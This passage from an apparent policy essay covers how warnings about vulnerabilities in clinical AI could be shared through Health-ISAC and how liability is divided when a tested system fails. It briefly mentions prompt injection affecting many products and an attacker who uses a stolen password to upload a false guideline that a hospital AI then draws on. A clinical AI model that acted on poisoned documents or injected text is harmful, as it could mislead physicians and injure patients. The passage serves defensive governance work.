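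Hospitals then need to hear about the flaw. Health-ISAC, a non-profit, lets hospitals, device makers and other health companies exchange warnings about threats. DORA similarly allows financial firms to share attackers' techniques with one another. The FDA's 2016 guidance gives manufacturers a reason to join such a group. Members can skip a formal report on some serious vulnerabilities if nobody has been seriously harmed, they fix the flaw within 60 days and they meet certain other conditions.

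A conventional warning names a product and the affected versions. That works for an unpatched copy of vLLM, but a prompt injection may affect dozens of products to different degrees. Health-ISAC could circulate a harmless version of the attack through a restricted channel so each hospital's test team could try it. Some small hospitals may not be able to afford Health-ISAC membership, so urgent warnings should also go to non-members.

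### Liability when a tested system fails

Passing a test shouldn't free a supplier from liability, since no test can rule out every attack. Likewise, under DORA, financial firms remain fully responsible for complying with the law, even when an outside supplier takes part in the test.

New EU rules on product liability also keep responsibility with the manufacturer. They cover software, including AI, and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. If an attacker exploited a defect, the attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

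In the United States, whether following the regulations protects a supplier from liability depends largely on state law. The supplier can usually offer compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't normally a complete defence. The main exception is that federal law blocks many claims over the highest-risk devices once they have gone through the FDA's most demanding approval process. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, so their makers get less protection.

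Liability may also depend on who controlled the part that failed. If an attacker used a stolen password to upload a false guideline, and the hospital had let every employee upload documents, the hospital would probably be partly to blame. If the hospital then deleted the guideline but the manufacturer had provided no way to clear the cached answers, the manufacturer might share the blame. A laboratory that reported a cache test it never ran could also be liable, which is a good reason to require testers to carry insurance. The physician who followed the advice may face a claim too, despite having had the least chance of detecting the attack.

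Poorly designed liability rules can discourage testing. A red team's report might become evidence that the supplier knew about a flaw, while a supplier that never tested could claim ignorance. A legal duty to test would remove much of the advantage of not testing, because skipping the tests would itself break the law.

Lawmakers could also give suppliers limited credit for fixing flaws quickly. A 2021 amendment to US health data law requires HHS, when setting a fine, to consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. A similar rule for clinical AI could lower fines for suppliers that tested properly and fixed the flaws they found, without reducing the compensation an injured patient could claim.
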